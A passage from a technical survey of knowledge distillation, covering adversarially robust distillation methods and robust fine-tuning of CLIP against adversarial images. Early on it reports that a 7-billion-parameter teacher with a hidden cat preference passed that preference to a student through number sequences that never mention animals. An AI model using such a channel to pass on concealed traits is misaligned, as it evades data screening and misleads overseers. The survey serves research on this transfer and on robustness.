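$$\nabla L_{\text{task}}(\theta_0)^\top\Delta_S=-\frac{\eta}{\eta_T}\,\|J\Delta_T\|^2\;\le\;0$$

To first order, imitating the teacher on noise therefore either lowers the student's loss on digits or leaves it unchanged. This argument holds whatever the image shows, but it requires the student and teacher to start from the same weights. If the student starts from different weights, the difference between their outputs mostly reflects the two random starting points, so reducing it gives the student little information about what the teacher learned.

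The theorem doesn't cover real training, which takes many steps. Kitkana and Arora measured the angle between the student's distillation gradient and the gradient that would improve digit recognition. The cosine was positive on 78% of steps but averaged only 0.0075. When they removed the shared component wherever it was positive, the student's accuracy fell to 10.14%, though the student still matched the teacher's extra outputs as well as before. This is good evidence that the small alignment causes the learning, at least in this network.

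Li and colleagues found that noise worked better than real digits as input. They argue that noise activates a wider range of the network's features than real images do. That may be right, but their derivation also predicts weak transfer when the distillation images share few feature directions with the test images, and it is hard to see why this would apply to digits when the test images are digits too.

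They also observed the effect in a language model with 7 billion parameters. A teacher with a hidden preference for cats generated sequences of numbers that contained no mention of animals. A student fine-tuned on these sequences named the cat as its favorite animal in 91.1% of responses, compared with 3.1% for the original model and 2.9% for a student trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher.

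The extra outputs are not reliable targets under the earlier definition, because a noise image has no correct answer for them to convey. But a target can be meaningless as a label and still carry information about the teacher's weights, which a student with the same starting weights can use. In *Data-Free Learning of Student Networks*, a student trained on Gaussian noise to match the teacher's class probabilities, rather than extra outputs, reached only 14.89% on CIFAR-10. That student was a smaller network, so it could not share the teacher's starting weights.

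## Distilling robustness when the student's attacks also fool the teacher

Unlike noise, an attacked image still has a correct label, because it shows the same object. Adversarial distillation uses such images to make a student resistant to attack, usually with targets from an adversarially trained teacher. The attacks target the current student, so they change as it improves. Designers must decide whether to give the teacher the clean image or the attacked one. The clean image is easier to classify, while the attacked image shows how the teacher responds under attack but may fool it too.

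### Which image the teacher sees

In the formulas below, $x$ is the clean image, $\tilde x$ the attacked one, $y$ the true label, and $D$ the KL divergence between two predictions. Papers on these methods differ on the order of its two arguments, so $D$ here can mean either order.

Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, introduced a method known as ARD. It uses PGD to find an $\tilde x$ that raises the student's cross-entropy loss on $y$, then trains the student to minimize

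$$\lambda\,T^2\,D\big(p_S(\tilde x),\,p_T(x)\big)+(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(p_S(x),y\big)$$

The teacher sees only the clean image, and the student learns to give the same answer when shown an attacked version. Goldblum and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1 in most experiments, which removes the label term. When they gave the teacher the attacked image, both clean and robust accuracy fell.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening*, used two teachers, one adversarially trained and one ordinary. They wanted to reduce robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked test images peaks partway through training and then declines. Zhu and colleagues call this method AKD² and say that both teachers receive the attacked image and that the student also learns from the true label.

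Zi, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation*, dropped the true labels altogether. Their method, RSLAD, looks for the $\tilde x$ that moves the student furthest from the teacher's clean-image prediction, then minimizes

$$(1-\lambda)\,D\big(p_S(x),p_T(x)\big)+\lambda\,D\big(p_S(\tilde x),p_T(x)\big)$$

Two further methods address the teacher's reliability and the search for attacks. Zhu and colleagues' IAD adds a term to either ARD or AKD² that makes the student rely partly on its own predictions. AdaAD, from Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Accuracy and Robustness of Student Models via Adaptive Adversarial Distillation*, searches for images on which the two networks disagree. The table compares all five:

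| Method | What the attack increases | Image behind the teacher's target |
|---|---|---|
| ARD | student's loss on the true label | clean |
| AKD² | student's loss on the true label | attacked |
| RSLAD | gap between student on attacked image and teacher on clean image | clean |
| IAD, based on ARD | student's loss on the true label | clean |
| IAD, based on AKD² | student's loss on the true label | attacked |
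| AdaAD | gap between student and teacher on the same attacked image | attacked |

The entry for IAD based on ARD is easy to get wrong because the teacher classifies the attacked image in Zhu and colleagues' general formula for adversarial distillation, and they use ARD as their main example. But in their algorithm for this variant, the teacher classifies the clean image, as in ARD. The choice between giving the teacher clean or attacked images also arises in methods for making CLIP robust.

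### Targets from clean images

A student can inherit some robustness without seeing any attacks. Goldblum and colleagues distilled an adversarially trained ResNet-18 into MobileNetV2, a much smaller network, using only clean CIFAR-10 images. Under a 20-step PGD attack, the teacher classified 44.46% of images correctly and the student 38.21%. But the result depended heavily on the teacher. A larger teacher with 56.61% robust accuracy produced a student with only 21.69%. On CIFAR-100, almost no robustness transferred. With ARD, the students of the two CIFAR-10 teachers reached 50.22% and 50.42% robust accuracy.

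Much of that robustness comes from training on attacked images, not from the teacher. When Goldblum and colleagues used ARD with an ordinary ResNet-18 teacher, which got every attacked image wrong, the student still reached 44.61% robust accuracy, compared with 46.90% for adversarial training without a teacher. The ordinary teacher lowered robustness only to a limited extent because it never had to classify an attacked image during distillation.

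Maroto, Ortiz-Jiménez and Frossard (2022) made a similar comparison in *On the benefits of knowledge distillation for adversarial robustness*. Their method, AKD (unrelated to AKD²), mixes the true label with the teacher's prediction for the attacked image. When they used an ordinary teacher and relied mostly on its soft labels, RSLAD students kept some robustness, but AKD students did not. They attribute this difference to RSLAD giving the teacher clean images.

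Even on clean images, though, a robust teacher gives more useful soft labels than an ordinary one. Zi and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 student with RSLAD and three kinds of target. The student reached 51.49% accuracy under AutoAttack with a robust teacher's soft labels and 42.87% with an ordinary teacher's. Label smoothing, which needs no teacher and spreads a fixed share of the true class's probability over the other classes, gave 47.88%. The ordinary teacher's labels were worse than label smoothing even though ordinary networks are usually more accurate on clean images. This may be because the ordinary teacher's predictions were more concentrated on the true class.

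Zhou and Pei (2025) argue in *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* that an ordinary network can still provide correct guidance if the method also makes the network's targets easier to learn. Zi and colleagues' result doesn't rule this out, because they used the ordinary teacher's soft labels unchanged.

### The teacher's falling accuracy

Zhu and colleagues measured a fixed teacher's accuracy on CIFAR-10 images altered to fool the student. This accuracy fell as distillation went on, while accuracy on clean images stayed constant. They explain that attacks on a more robust student are harder, and that the teacher never encountered such attacks in training.

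The decline also fits Mądry and colleagues' finding that attacks transfer to a robust network much better from another robust network than from an ordinary one. Early in training, the student is not yet robust, so its attacks probably transfer poorly to the teacher. They may transfer better later because the student has become more like it.

The teacher's accuracy has a lower limit because the student's perturbations stay within the same bound that the teacher was trained to withstand. On a given set of images, its accuracy under the student's attacks can't fall below its accuracy under the worst perturbations within that bound. The student's attacks gradually expose a weakness that the teacher already had.

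Zhu and colleagues divide the training images by the teacher's answers:

| Teacher on clean image | Teacher on attacked image | Recommended guidance | Number of images during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | teacher | falls |
| right | wrong | teacher and student | rises |
| wrong | wrong | student | constant |

The caption of their plot states that the number of images the teacher gets right both times increases. The text states that it decreases, and only the text is consistent with the falling accuracy.

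They leave out images that the teacher misclassifies when clean but classifies correctly when attacked. They argue that this cannot happen, because the attack maximizes the loss and so can only make a wrong prediction worse. But the attack maximizes the student's loss, not the teacher's, so a perturbation that makes the student less likely to predict "cat" could make the teacher more likely to predict it.

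The argument could fail even if the attacks targeted the teacher itself. Suppose the teacher gives the true class a probability of 0.40 on the clean image and gives two other classes 0.45 and 0.15. On the attacked image, the three probabilities become 0.36, 0.32 and 0.32. The attack has raised the loss on the true class from 0.92 to 1.02 but changed the prediction from wrong to right. Such cases are probably uncommon, but Zhu and colleagues assumed there were none and did not count them.

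### IAD's weight on the teacher

IAD replaces the three groups with a continuous weight, based on the probability that the teacher gives the true class of the attacked image:

$$\alpha = p_T(y\mid\tilde x)^{\beta}$$

In the main experiments, the version based on ARD minimizes

$$D\big(p_S(\tilde x),p_T(x)\big)+(1-\alpha)\,D\big(p_S(\tilde x),p_S(x)\big)$$

The second term, which Zhu and colleagues call student introspection, pulls the student's prediction for the attacked image toward its prediction for the clean image. In the version based on AKD², $\alpha$ also multiplies the term for the robust teacher. The method fixes $\alpha$ at 1 for an initial period (60 of 200 epochs in the main ARD-based test on CIFAR-10) because the student's predictions are still poor.

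With the chosen value of $\beta = 0.1$, the weight changes very little:

| Teacher's probability for the true class | $\alpha$ at $\beta=0.1$ | Weight on the student's own prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.37 |

A teacher that assigns the true class a probability of only 1% is almost certainly wrong, yet $\alpha$ is still 0.63. $\alpha$ falls below one half only when that probability is under 0.1%. At $\beta = 1$, $\alpha$ would equal that probability.

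Computing $\alpha$ also requires the true label. Without it, the teacher's confidence doesn't show whether its prediction is correct. IAD therefore can't solve the problem for data-free distillation or other distillation on unlabeled images, where the student has no source of correct answers besides the teacher.

The introspection term adds stability but no information about the correct class. If the student classifies a clean image of a cat as a dog, the term trains it to keep that answer under attack. The recommendation to rely on the student wherever the teacher misclassifies the clean image is sound only if the student does better on those images. Zhu and colleagues show that the student becomes more accurate on its attacked images overall, but not that it is more accurate on those the teacher misclassifies when clean.

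### Where IAD's gains come from

The table shows clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack for ResNet-18 students on CIFAR-10. One teacher was trained with standard adversarial training and the other with TRADES, a variant that penalizes differences between a network's predictions for clean and attacked images. Both teachers were also ResNet-18s.

| | Standard teacher: clean | Standard teacher: robust | TRADES teacher: clean | TRADES teacher: robust |
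|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher itself | 83.06% | 46.70% | 81.26% | 49.47% |
| ARD | 83.13% | 48.05% | 81.50% | 49.92% |
| IAD, based on ARD | 82.09% | 48.66% | 80.63% | 50.17% |
| AKD² | 83.52% | 48.08% | 83.49% | 48.52% |
| IAD, based on AKD² | 83.21% | 48.58% | 83.76% | 48.91% |

IAD improved robust accuracy in all four comparisons, but only by 0.25 to 0.61 points, and it usually lowered clean accuracy. With a larger network as both teacher and student, robust accuracy fell in one of the four comparisons, where adding IAD to AKD² took the student of a TRADES-trained teacher from 52.12% to 51.85%.

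Other experiments by Zhu and colleagues suggest that little of the gain comes from detecting bad targets. Giving less weight to the teacher in AKD², without the introspection term, raised accuracy under 20-step PGD only from 51.36% to 51.49%. In the ARD-based version, multiplying the teacher's term by $\alpha$ lowered accuracy from 52.14% to 51.77%.

This makes sense, because the target in that version comes from the clean image. When the teacher gets the clean image right and the attacked one wrong, the target is still right, and reducing its weight discards good supervision. The falling accuracy that motivates IAD is a problem for AKD², AKD and AdaAD, which learn from the teacher's predictions for attacked images, but it does not affect ARD's targets. If the teacher is wrong on the clean image and right on the attacked one, $\alpha$ indicates a good teacher even though the target is wrong.

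The introspection term seems to matter more. It is the same kind of penalty that TRADES uses, and it worked better against attacks when its weight did not depend on the teacher. Replacing the weight $1-\alpha$ with a constant 1 raised accuracy under PGD from 52.14% to 54.14%, and a constant 4 raised it to 55.78%. Clean accuracy fell from 82.09% to 80.04% with a weight of 1 and to 77.34% with a weight of 4.

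Some of that improvement is specific to PGD. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses a different loss, a weight of 4 raised accuracy by only 0.55 points. The variable weight may still be worth using as a compromise between clean and robust accuracy.

Zi and colleagues' comparison also suggests that how a method searches for attacks can matter at least as much as how it weights the teacher. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 students with a larger TRADES-trained teacher reached 49.19% accuracy under AutoAttack with ARD, 49.10% with IAD and 51.49% with RSLAD. RSLAD trained for 300 epochs, but training ARD for as long raised its accuracy only to 49.70%. Replacing only ARD's attack with RSLAD's gave 50.35%, and replacing only its training loss gave 49.94%.

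### Searching for disagreement

AdaAD changes the search itself. It looks for

$$\tilde x=\arg\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon} D\big(p_S(x'),\,p_T(x')\big)$$

and then trains the student to match the teacher's prediction for that same image. Each step of the search needs gradients through both networks, because moving the image changes both predictions. In RSLAD's search, the teacher's clean-image prediction stays fixed.

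Huang and colleagues object to fixed targets because such targets train the student to give the same prediction everywhere around an image. They argue that this makes the student too smooth and lowers its accuracy on clean images. A target that varies with the perturbed image avoids this, but only if the teacher's predictions vary in a meaningful way.

The search has no term for whether the teacher is right. Suppose that an image shows a cat, the only alternative is a dog, and the search can reach three altered versions:

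| Altered image | Teacher's probability for cat | Student's probability for cat | Student's loss on "cat" | KL, teacher first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fools only the student | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.20 | 0.53 |
| fools only the teacher | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| fools both | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.20 | 0.03 |

ARD's attack would avoid the image that fools only the teacher, because the student's loss on it is low. AdaAD's search scores that image as highly as the one that fools only the student, and training on it would teach the student to replace a right answer with a wrong one. The disagreement objective in data-free distillation has the same weakness.

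But AdaAD's search is also unlikely to choose an image that fools both networks in the same way, which an attack on the label can easily produce. So it changes which of the teacher's errors reach the student, but doesn't necessarily increase their number. The student is usually the less robust network, so the search probably finds more of the student's errors than the teacher's. Huang and colleagues don't report the teacher's accuracy on the images the search finds, which would settle the question.

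It is also unclear whether avoiding shared errors helps. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, which tries to explain why some strong teachers harm their students, cites evidence that students overfit when too few of their attacks transfer to the teacher.

### Results for AdaAD

Dong, Koniusz and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation by Reducing the Student-Teacher Variance Gap*, ran the older methods again with other teachers. The next table combines their results with those of Huang and colleagues. It shows the accuracy of ResNet-18 students under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, with the teachers in order of robustness:

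| | Teacher at 48.90% (Dong) | Teacher at 51.79% (Huang) | Teacher at 57.71% (Huang) | Teacher at 61.03% (Dong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | 49.19% | 48.62% | 48.07% | 49.40% |
| IAD | 48.90% | 48.82% | 49.85% | 49.09% |
| RSLAD | 50.78% | 48.45% | 48.66% | 51.36% |
| AdaAD | 49.92% | 50.06% | 51.37% | 52.36% |

AdaAD did best with the three more robust teachers but trailed RSLAD with the weakest. With that teacher, Dong and colleagues used MobileNetV2 as both teacher and student, and AdaAD reached 46.98%, slightly below the teacher's 47.15%, while RSLAD reached 49.74%. One would expect this if targets from attacked images are only as good as the teacher's robustness.

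The evidence is mixed, however. When Huang and colleagues used the same architecture for the teacher and student, AdaAD narrowly beat RSLAD, 49.61% to 49.06%. With Dong and colleagues' strongest teacher and a MobileNetV2 student, RSLAD beat AdaAD, 50.38% to 49.49%, so the student's capacity probably matters too.

Huang and colleagues also combined AdaAD with IAD, because they accept that teachers are sometimes wrong on attacked images. Robust accuracy rose from 51.37% to 52.96% with their stronger teacher and from 50.06% to 50.74% with the weaker one. But with the weaker teacher and a MobileNetV2 student, robust accuracy fell from 47.97% to 46.03%. IAD's introspection term can improve robustness by itself, so the gains don't prove that AdaAD used bad targets.

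Huang and colleagues widened the search for training perturbations, raising the bound from 8/255 to 32/255, but still tested at 8/255. Under every other method they tried, the student's clean accuracy fell below 60% and its robust accuracy below 40%. Under AdaAD, the student's clean accuracy hardly changed, and its robust accuracy rose from 50.06% to 52.86%, above the teacher's 51.79%. With the stronger teacher, the student's robust accuracy reached 54.23%.

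A perturbation of 32/255 can visibly alter an image, so the clean image's label may no longer fit. The teacher's prediction for the altered image can be less certain or different. Such predictions may often be wrong about the original object, but they still improved the student.

### Separating the search from the target

AdaAD changes both the search and the teacher's input, so we can't tell from its results which change helps. Some of Dong and colleagues' experiments come closer to separating the two, using a baseline that keeps RSLAD's search but takes the target for each attacked image from the teacher's prediction for that image. With their strongest teacher, the baseline's ResNet-18 student reached 51.27% on CIFAR-10 and 27.23% on CIFAR-100, compared with 51.36% and 27.52% for RSLAD. The loss weights may also have differed, but with a teacher this robust, giving it clean or attacked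 images seems to make little difference when the search stays the same.

Their full method, STARSHIP, also matches how teacher and student features vary together across a batch of images. They tested it with each search, using the teacher's predictions for attacked images both times:

| Setting, ResNet-18 student | RSLAD's search: clean / robust | AdaAD's search: clean / robust |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, large teacher | 86.47% / 53.78% | 87.04% / 54.47% |
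| CIFAR-100, large teacher | 61.54% / 29.30% | 62.19% / 28.28% |
| CIFAR-10, same architecture | 81.97% / 52.42% | 82.62% / 51.89% |

Searching for disagreement improved clean accuracy each time but improved robust accuracy only in the first setting. It is also slower. In a test with one-step attacks, an epoch took 112 seconds with AdaAD and 42 with RSLAD.

Work from 2026 still uses the older methods as baselines, although newer methods have better reported results. *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples* (2026) builds two altered versions of each image, one to attack the student and one that favors the teacher, and limits the teacher's cross-entropy loss. It reports the highest AutoAttack accuracy among the student methods it tested on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with two student architectures. The limit directly addresses the gap in AdaAD's search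 because it can exclude images that the teacher gets badly wrong. If the loss is measured against the true label, as is usual, the method needs labeled images, as IAD does.

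## Making CLIP robust: clean or attacked images as the teacher's input

Most teachers in adversarial distillation are adversarially trained. Methods for CLIP, a large model that relates images to text, usually have no such teacher, because training a robust CLIP from scratch takes too much compute. Researchers instead fine-tune a copy of CLIP on attacked images and use the original, frozen, as the teacher to preserve what CLIP has already learned. But the original has almost no resistance to attacks, so it may matter a good deal whether it receives the clean image or the attacked one.

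### CLIP and TeCoA

CLIP consists of an image encoder $h$ and a text encoder $g$. Its developers trained them together on 400 million images with captions, so that an image and its caption get similar feature vectors. This makes zero-shot classification possible, meaning that CLIP can sort images into new classes without further training. For each class, the user writes a prompt $t_k$ such as "a photo of a cat". The predicted probability of class $k$ is

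$$p_k(x)=\frac{\exp\big(\cos(h(x),g(t_k))/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(\cos(h(x),g(t_j))/\tau\big)}$$

where $\tau$ is a temperature carried over from CLIP's original training. The cosine depends only on the angle between two vectors, so the length of $h(x)$ has no effect on classification, though it can matter for other uses of CLIP.

Mao and colleagues were the first to fine-tune CLIP to resist attacks. Their method, TeCoA, applies ordinary adversarial training with true labels to these probabilities. It adjusts only the image encoder and uses no teacher.

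In *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used TeCoA to fine-tune the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP on TinyImageNet with perturbations of up to 1/255, then tested it on TinyImageNet and 15 other datasets. Under ten-step PGD, average accuracy rose from 17.38% for the original CLIP to 26.96%, but clean accuracy fell from 59.98% to 46.99%.

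*Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons for such losses. First, TeCoA trains the image features against a fixed set of class names, which can distort how those features relate to any other text. Second, because cosine similarity ignores length, fine-tuning can change the length of each feature vector arbitrarily. This doesn't harm classification, but it can disrupt larger systems that use CLIP's features directly.

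### PMG-AFT: the teacher sees the attacked image

Wang and colleagues' own method, PMG-AFT, adds the frozen original as a teacher. The attack is the same as in TeCoA, and both networks receive the attacked image $\tilde x$. With $p_S$ for the copy being fine-tuned and $p_T$ for the original, the loss is

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(p_S(\tilde x),y\big)+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_S(\tilde x)\,\|\,p_T(\tilde x)\big)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_S(\tilde x)\,\|\,p_S(x)\big)$$

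The last term doesn't involve the teacher. It asks the student to give the same prediction for the attacked image as for the clean one. The table shows average accuracy over the 16 datasets as the terms are added:

| Loss | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| True labels only (TeCoA) | 46.99% | 26.96% |
| With the teacher term | 58.28% | 28.44% |
| With the teacher and consistency terms | 55.72% | 32.04% |

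The teacher helped mainly on clean images, even though it received only attacked ones. Most of the gain in robustness came with the consistency term, which resembles the introspection term in IAD. The ablation has no run with the consistency term alone, so it doesn't show whether that gain depends on the teacher.

The student starts as an exact copy of the teacher, so the teacher term is zero at first and grows only as fine-tuning changes the student's predictions. The term discourages change whether the original predictions were right or wrong, which may explain why a teacher with no real robustness can help this much.

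Where they were wrong, the teacher term works against the label, and the label can outweigh it only if the teacher is not too confident in its error. Suppose that an attacked image shows a cat, the only other class is dog, and the teacher gives the cat a probability of 0.2. With $\alpha=1$ and no consistency term, the loss is lowest when the student gives the cat 0.58, so the student still learns the right answer. If the teacher gives the cat only 0.01, the loss is lowest at 0.28, and the student learns the wrong answer.

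Wang and colleagues don't report how often the teacher was wrong during training. The original's robust accuracy of 17.38% doesn't measure this, because it comes from attacks computed on the original, while the training attacks target the changing copy. At the start of training the two networks are identical, so the attacks probably fool both. The original correctly classified only 0.39% of attacked test images from TinyImageNet, the source of the training images. As the copy changes, its attacks may fool the original less often.

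*CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (Xing, Zhao and Sebe, 2025) examines how attacks affect the features of an unmodified CLIP. Xing et al. added a little random noise to clean and attacked images and measured how far the features moved relative to their length. The features of attacked images moved unusually little, which Xing et al. call false stability. Stable features are therefore not necessarily reliable. False stability might also help flag bad targets without labels, but the paper reports it for attacks on the same model, and attacks on a fine-tuned copy may not produce it in the original.

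### Matching the original's features on attacked images

Wang and colleagues also tried other ways of matching the teacher:

| What the student matches | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs, by KL divergence | 55.71% | 31.95% |
| Outputs, by L2 distance | 48.21% | 27.23% |
| Features, by cosine | 52.98% | 24.53% |
| Features, by L2 distance | 38.32% | 22.90% |

Matching features by L2 distance gave worse results than TeCoA, which has no teacher. This may be because the attack damages the original model's features, and the student learns to copy the damaged features. Outputs may be a safer target because they keep only how a feature vector compares with the class prompts.

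The table does not prove this. Switching from KL to L2 distance also made results worse when the student matched outputs, so part of the fall comes from the distance measure. L2 distances can also be on a very different scale from KL divergences, so a weight that suits one may be far too large or small for the other. Matching features by cosine kept most of the clean accuracy, but robust accuracy was still below TeCoA's, which is better evidence against copying attacked features. A direct test would repeat the experiment with the original model's features for clean images as the target.

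A more recent experiment points the other way. Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, fine-tune CLIP on a million images and captions from the web, using CLIP's original training objective instead of class labels. Their method, AdvFLYP, can add terms that match outputs, features or both. In each case, the student's result for an attacked image has to stay close to two others: the original's result for the same attacked image and the student's own result for the clean one. The next table gives averages over 14 datasets, with robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack:

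| Added terms | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.27% | 34.94% |
| Outputs | 53.86% | 37.40% |
| Features | 57.50% | 35.01% |
| Outputs and features | 55.84% | 37.74% |

Here, matching features improved clean accuracy by more than three points and did not reduce robustness. Xing and colleagues attribute the difference from PMG-AFT to their noisy web images, which they think distort features more without such a constraint. But they also scale every feature vector to length 1 before comparing, so differences in length can't distort the L2 distance. Since each term combines two comparisons, the benefit may also come from the student's own clean features rather than from the teacher. Attacked features are evidently not always harmful targets, but neither experiment isolates their effect.

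### FARE: the teacher sees the clean image

Schlarmann and colleagues avoid the problem by never giving the original an attacked image. Their method, FARE, uses no labels or text. With $h_S$ and $h_T$ as the image encoders of the student and the original, the loss for one image is

$$L(x)=\max_{\|\tilde x-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\big\|h_S(\tilde x)-h_T(x)\big\|_2^2$$

PGD searches for the perturbation that moves the student's features furthest from the original CLIP's features for the clean image, and training then reduces that distance. The search can also leave the image unchanged, so a loss of zero would mean that the student exactly matches the original on the clean image too. Fine-tuning took two passes through ImageNet, about 0.2% of the compute used to train CLIP.

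Theorem 3.1 in their paper connects closeness in feature space to zero-shot classification. For any text $t$,

$$\big|\cos(h_S(x),g(t))-\cos(h_T(x),g(t))\big|\le\min\!\left(\frac{2}{\|h_T(x)\|_2},\frac{2}{\|h_S(x)\|_2}\right)\big\|h_S(x)-h_T(x)\big\|_2$$

Suppose the original's feature vector for an image has length 10, and its cosine is 0.28 with the prompt for cat and 0.22 with the prompt for dog. The prediction remains cat as long as each cosine changes by less than 0.03, half the gap. The theorem guarantees this if the distance between the student's vector and the original's is less than 0.15, or 1.5% of the original's length. At a distance of 1, the bound on the change is about 0.2, which is too large to guarantee the prediction. For small distances, the bound is about twice the largest change that can occur.

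The proof holds for any two feature vectors, so it also covers the comparison that matters under attack, between the student's features for the attacked image and the original CLIP's features for the clean image. But it only limits how far the student departs from its teacher. If the original CLIP classifies a clean photograph of a cat as a dog, a perfect FARE student will do the same, with or without an attack.

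Schlarmann and colleagues tested the encoders inside LLaVA, which passes CLIP's image features to a language model that can then describe the image or answer questions about it. They replaced only the image encoder. The scores below average two captioning and two question-answering benchmarks, which use different scales, so only the comparisons within a column are meaningful:

| Image encoder | Clean | Attacked at 2/255 | Attacked at 4/255 |
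|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.2 | 2.25 | 1.0 |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 61.6 | 28.3 | 19.0 |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 71.1 | 33.2 | 20.1 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 55.2 | 33.1 | 24.0 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 65.0 | 36.2 | 26.3 |

FARE beat TeCoA in every comparison, most clearly on clean images. In OpenFlamingo, a similar system, it trailed in one of six comparisons.

This test favors FARE by design. LLaVA's language model had learned to work with the original features, including their length, and only FARE is designed to preserve them. The result is good evidence for using the original's features as targets when other components depend on them. It provides little evidence about whether the teacher should receive clean or attacked inputs, because TeCoA has no teacher.

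### TGA-ZSR: attention maps from clean images

*Text-Guided Attention is All You Need* (Yu, Zhang and Xu, 2024) also gives the original CLIP clean images but matches a different quantity. CLIP's image encoder computes a vector for each patch of the image before it produces a single feature vector for the whole image. Comparing each patch vector with the text features of the true class gives a map $A(x)$ of where the image matches the class name. In the paper's examples, attacks moved the high values in this map from the object to the background or to another object.

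Their method, TGA-ZSR, trains the student to keep the original's map:

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(p_S(\tilde x),y\big)+\alpha\,\big\|A_S(\tilde x)-A_T(x)\big\|_2+\beta\,\big\|A_S(x)-A_T(x)\big\|_2$$

Both added terms take their target from the clean image. With labels alone, average accuracy was 44.97% on clean images and 29.45% under 100-step PGD. The first added term raised these to 49.96% and 31.71%, and the second to 56.48% and 41.96%. The second term gave the larger gain, although it matches the original model using only clean images in both networks.

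Yu and colleagues compared the methods after fine-tuning ViT-B/32 on TinyImageNet at 1/255:

| Method | Teacher's input | Clean | 100-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | | 64.42% | 4.90% | 0.09% |
| TeCoA | no teacher | 45.81% | 28.06% | 26.55% |
| PMG-AFT | attacked | 46.60% | 32.51% | 30.78% |
| FARE | clean | 59.85% | 18.25% | 19.78% |
| TGA-ZSR | clean | 56.44% | 42.09% | 30.86% |

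TGA-ZSR's results seem to support clean inputs strongly under PGD but much less under AutoAttack, where its lead over PMG-AFT shrinks to 0.08 points. Xing and colleagues reran both methods on ImageNet and found a much larger drop for TGA-ZSR. Its accuracy fell from 37.93% under PGD to 0.07% under AutoAttack, while PMG-AFT's fell only from 35.85% to 33.89%. Yu and colleagues used a smaller weight $\beta$ for their AutoAttack experiments, 0.009 instead of 0.05, which may explain part of the disagreement. Either way, TGA-ZSR's results under PGD don't reliably indicate how robust it is.

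### A teacher that was not the target of the attack

The teacher could also be an ordinary CLIP with a different architecture from the student's. Since attacks transfer only partly between networks, such a teacher may still classify the attacked image correctly. Fu, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable*, found that this often happens with CLIP. They computed attacks on one of four versions and tested them on the other three, none of which had adversarial training. The other three kept most of their accuracy, and under attacks on ViT-B/32 they retained at least 75% of their clean accuracy even with perturbations of 8/255. Fu and colleagues call this proxy adversarial robustness.

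They then used a frozen ViT-B/16 as the proxy, or teacher, for a ViT-B/32 student. In the basic version, the attack targets the student, and the student learns to match the proxy's prediction for the same attacked image:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_S(\tilde x)\,\|\,p_T(\tilde x)\big)$$

This is the teacher term from PMG-AFT with a different network as the teacher. The full method adds a remedy for the resulting loss of clean accuracy. The table gives averages over 16 datasets, with ten-step PGD at 1/255:

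| Method | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| PMG-AFT | 55.18% | 29.95% |
| Proxy sees attacked images | 52.31% | 38.06% |
| Proxy sees clean images first, then attacked ones | 57.75% | 35.16% |

The remedy begins with a warm-up at a low learning rate, in which the proxy receives the clean image and the student learns to give the same prediction for the attacked version. Fu and colleagues keep a running average of the student's weights during this phase. In the main phase, the proxy receives attacked images and the learning rate is 1,000 times higher. Each epoch starts from an equal mixture of the student's current weights and the warm-up average, which keeps the student from moving too far from the original CLIP.

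Clean accuracy rose by 5.44 points and robust accuracy fell by 2.90. The remedy uses clean targets, but it also changes the learning rate and mixes weights, so these results don't isolate the effect of the targets. Mixing alone could produce this trade-off, since it pulls the student back toward a model that is accurate on clean images but easy to attack.

The evidence suggests that Fu and colleagues' proxy looks robust because nobody attacked it, although their term implies that it is robust. ViT-B/32 also looks robust when the attack targets another CLIP model, but AutoAttack reduces its average accuracy to 1.74% when it targets ViT-B/32 itself. Attacks on CLIP also seem narrowly fitted to the objective used to compute them. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) reports that attacks based on ordinary cosine similarity may fail against the same CLIP model when a similarity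 measure with richer text descriptions replaces cosine similarity.

Fu and colleagues tried to test this with an adaptive attack that uses gradients from both the student and the proxy. The student's accuracy was 42.48% under this attack, compared with 35.16% under the ordinary attack on the student alone. An attacker with more information should do at least as well, but the combined attack was weaker because it partly targeted the proxy, which is not used after training. AutoAttack on the student is more informative, and it reduced accuracy to 11.43%. That is still above the 5.58% that Fu and colleagues report for PMG-AFT, but Wang and colleagues had measured 17.91% for PMG-AFT under AutoAttack with the same bound.

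A different architecture alone does not protect a teacher. Among ordinary image classifiers, attacks computed on a small ResNet reduced a VGG network's accuracy from 92.97% to 14.57%, and five other networks did even worse. Fu and colleagues suspect that training on images and text makes versions of CLIP differ from one another more than ordinary classifiers do, but they have not established the cause.

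The proxy would fail a direct attack, but that may not matter for distillation, because a teacher that isn't robust can still be right about images made to attack another network. This advantage may fade as the student becomes more like the proxy, much as the accuracy of Zhu and colleagues' adversarially trained teachers declined during distillation. Fu and colleagues measured how well attacks transfer between unmodified CLIPs, but not how well they transfer from the student as it changes.

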